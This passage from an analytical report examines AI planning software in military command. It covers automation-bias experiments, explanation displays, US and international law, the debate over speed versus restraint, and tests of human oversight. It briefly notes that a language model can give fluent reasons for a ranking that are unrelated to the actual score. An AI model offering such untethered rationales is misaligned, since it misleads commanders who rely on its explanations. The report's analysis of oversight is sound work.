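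The merit of many plans depends on what the enemy decides later, and no scout can observe in advance whether the enemy's reserve will fall for a feint. Other plans score well without any single reason that a commander could check. If a plan to cross a river at a ford scores 4 points higher than a plan to cross by helicopter, the lead may be the sum of a hundred small effects that only show up over thousands of simulated battles. The staff can rerun those battles, but usually only in the same simulation, which has the same errors. Some checks also take longer than the time available.

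It's also much easier to show that a plan is workable than that it is the best one. To check that it is the best, the staff would have to invent the alternatives themselves.

### Experiments on automation bias

There are only a few experiments on military personnel, and their results are more mixed than critics of human oversight assume. These critics often expect officers to simply accept what the software recommends, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because a machine gave it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that over-reliance erodes a user's ability to control a system, and examines cases from Tesla cars, airliners, and Army and Navy air defence.

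Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and others that testing was still under way.

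The main results cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages seem to be shares of all trials with AI advice, and about half of that advice was wrong by design. So the cadets gave in to roughly 8% of the wrong advice and the public to 18%, which agrees with Kahn and colleagues' adjusted estimates.

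The last row probably doesn't measure algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues call it that. The study counts advice as followed only when a participant changes the answer, so the row probably includes many cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch. If half of the advice was right, the study counts the cadets as rejecting 229 of about 258 pieces of good advice, or 89%, which is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have kept an answer out of confidence instead of distrust.

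The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Trusting tested systems more is sensible if the description is accurate. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result also suggests that a carelessly issued certificate could mislead officers.

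The study is encouraging, but its task was very different from planning. Participants had a guide to the aircraft, and commanders have nothing equivalent for identifying the correct plan. Participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably reduced automation bias, whereas many planning tools show the recommendation first. The study also could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software didn't alert them.

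*Black Box Warfare* is closer to real operations. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting system in two experiments. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but less when the system explained its recommendations. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is evidently the same research, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and more detailed information closed the gap.

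Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. It compares software with an analyst as sources of advice, and someone can trust the software less than the analyst while trusting both too much. One reader of Schneier's blog wonders whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching, and contrasts the result with reports that Israeli operators approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short decisions are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, the Lavender case reflects a policy set by commanders more than the failings of individual operators.

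Senior officers say they want human control. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who rated their trust in hypothetical AI systems on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems varied in nine ways, including precision, autonomy and civilian deaths. Average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people, 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and 0.47 for those with the most civilian deaths. But these are stated attitudes, and the descriptions included each system's results, which a commander doesn't yet know when choosing a plan.

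Better software may make officers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As an invented example, suppose 30% of one tool's plans are bad and officers miss a tenth of those, so 30 bad plans in every 1,000 reach the troops. With a better tool, only 3% of plans are bad, but officers have relaxed and miss 70% of them, so 21 reach the troops. The better tool produces 90% fewer bad plans, but only 30% fewer reach the troops.

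### What explanations can show

For a policy network, software can display the probability of each action and the recorded cases most similar to the present one. If the network gives the ford 0.7, but the most similar records all come from a much narrower river, an officer has a good reason to discount the figure. A value network outputs only a number, so other parts of the system have to supply the explanation. A tree search can show the enemy replies it considered, and separate outputs for time and casualties can show what makes up a score. Using the bridge figures from earlier:

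| Display | Example | What an officer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted enemy reply | Reserve moves to the ford | Compare it with intelligence on the reserve |
| Criteria behind the score | Ford: 100 − 20 casualties = 80 | Notice that fuel and villagers don't count |
| Runner-up | Helicopter: 78 | See that the lead equals two casualties |
| Search effort | Helicopter: no visits | Ask for a longer search |
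| Turning point | Ford loses its lead with three more casualties | Question the casualty estimate for the crossing |

(The search-effort row comes from the separate search example, where the program had not yet tried the helicopter plan after 20 passes.)

These displays take little effort to produce and would help a commander ask much sharper questions. Changing inputs one at a time, a common way to find out which ones matter, can mislead when the inputs interact. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of success. High water alone lowers it to 75%, and an early move by the reserve alone lowers it to 70%. If both happen, the battalion is trapped on the far bank and the chance drops to 20%. A display of single changes would show the drops of 5 and 10 points but not the 60-point drop.

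Explanations also describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. If the simulation leaves out the river's current, the current won't appear in any list of factors, even one that accurately describes the model. Another reader of Schneier's blog points out that an analyst who can see some of the inputs can't tell whether there are others the system doesn't show. A language model can write fluent reasons for a value network's ranking, but unless it has access to the calculation, its reasons may have nothing to do with the score.

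*Black Box Warfare* treats lower aversion and more thoughtful evaluation as benefits of explanations. Lower aversion helps only if the recommendations are good, because a persuasive explanation of a bad plan does harm. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which overly simple or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, and prompting people to verify the output independently worked best. A staff could apply this finding by ranking the plans itself before seeing the software's ranking.

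### Rules in force in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but not systems that present commanders with ranked courses of action, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They blame the neglect of such systems on the flawed presumption that a human in the loop solves the problem. Planning software is still subject to the ordinary rules on testing and buying military equipment, but it doesn't have to go through the directive's special reviews.

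The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. It treats adopting AI too slowly as a greater danger than systems that don't do quite what their developers intended. The strategy sets priorities but doesn't release commanders from any legal duty.

The international texts on automation bias are weak. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states should train personnel to understand AI systems and reduce the risk of automation bias, but it isn't binding. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included a similar measure in its draft text of May 2025, but a planner may again fall outside the text's scope because the group's subject is weapons.

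Under NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, AI applications should be explainable, traceable and governable, though each member has to turn these principles into its own rules. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper on the website of NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Scherrenburg examines where people are needed at each step of command. He describes systems, such as missile defence, that respond automatically once every part shows green, and warns about events outside the preset limits. A battalion's plan has no equivalent signal, because no sensor can confirm that the enemy will react as predicted. Scherrenburg also claims that planning tools base decisions on factual analysis instead of personal judgement, but he overlooks the judgements built into the reward.

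The law of armed conflict applies whether or not a planner counts as a weapon. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

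These duties apply to choosing among ranked plans. A commander who picks the top plan without asking what it would do to the village hasn't taken much precaution, whatever its score. Software could also make more precautions feasible. If it can find, within minutes, a plan with the same military effect and fewer civilian deaths, a commander would struggle to justify not asking for one. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, point out that legal debate has focused much more on autonomous weapons than on decision support.

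The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and monitors respect for this law, accepts that decision-support tools can help people, including by protecting civilians, but holds that people must make the legal judgements themselves. A planner may also need a formal legal review before use. Article 36 of the same protocol requires its members to review new means of warfare. Tal Mimran, a legal scholar quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications, argues that Israel's Gospel targeting system should count as a "means of warfare", although it is neither a weapon nor a decision-maker. If he is right and his argument extends to planners, they would need a legal review even though Directive 3000.09 does not cover them.

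### The case for speed and the case for restraint

Supporters of faster command decisions argue that the side that completes its command cycle first gains an operational advantage, and that people can no longer process all the data from satellites, drones and other sensors. They can cite results from targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a cell of over 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that users will hand over technical detail and spend more time on choices such as compliance with the law, but says this would happen "in a perfect world".

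Shereshevsky argues for restraint even when the software is right. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't attack everything. In his illustration, a human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. He and Yuval Shany suggest stricter limits for strikes that rely on these systems, such as presuming a strike illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm. He admits that this might encourage defenders to hide among civilians, and that the argument rests on theory, not data.

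The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that in real operations a human on the loop ends up rubber-stamping, because machines work faster than people can think. It also argues that an enemy can exploit a force's reliance on autonomy. The experiments on automation bias don't support the first claim in such general terms, but none of them reproduced the pace of a real battle.

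For a single plan, a staff can estimate how much a delay would reduce the chance of success. Suppose a plan succeeds 60% of the time if it is sound, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cut its chance of success to 10%. Its overall chance of success is 55%. An hour's check would reveal any flaw, and the battalion would then switch to its second plan, which succeeds 55% of the time. The check raises the overall chance to 59.5%, so it is worth making if an hour's delay lowers that chance by less than 4.5 percentage points. The delay might lower it by more if the enemy reserve is already driving towards the bridge. If the attack is set for the next morning, the delay might have no effect, and the commander would have no good reason to skip the check.

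### Testing the planner and its users together

Most of the published trials score the software's plans. To find out whether oversight works, an army has to test staffs and the software together. It could give the same missions to staffs without the software, to staffs with it, and to the software alone. If staffs with the software do no better than the software alone, their approval does not improve the plans. This is a real possibility, since Lushenko cites research in which human-machine teams did worse than the best people or the best AI working alone.

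Testers could measure oversight more directly by planting flawed plans among sound ones. If they mixed 50 flawed plans with several hundred sound ones and the staff caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. At 80%, the staff would miss 360 of the 1,800 invalid plans in the earlier example. Some of the planted faults should look reasonable, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and the staff should work under the time limits it would face in war.

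Testers should also remove a good plan from the displayed list and see whether anyone notices, because filtering makes omissions likely and the West Point experiment couldn't measure them. They should score surprising plans separately from ordinary ones. A capable opponent should then play against the plans the staff approves, preferably in a different simulation from the one that trained the planner.

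Testing has to continue after the software enters service. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends testing continuously and sharing the results among data scientists and operations analysts. It also recommends that units appoint responsible-AI officers to record system flaws and user mistakes, in the same way the services already report safety mishaps. These records would be more useful if they also showed which recommendations commanders rejected and why.

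If Simpson is right that responsibility moves towards the people who authorise a system, those people need to state what they have authorised. For the bridge planner, that might be attacks by a single battalion, against at most 20 enemy vehicles, across water no deeper than 60 centimetres. Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the software if its results get worse. The commander remains responsible for noticing when a battle falls outside the limits. That is fair only if the display shows the limits next to the plan and warns when the river rises above the depth limit.
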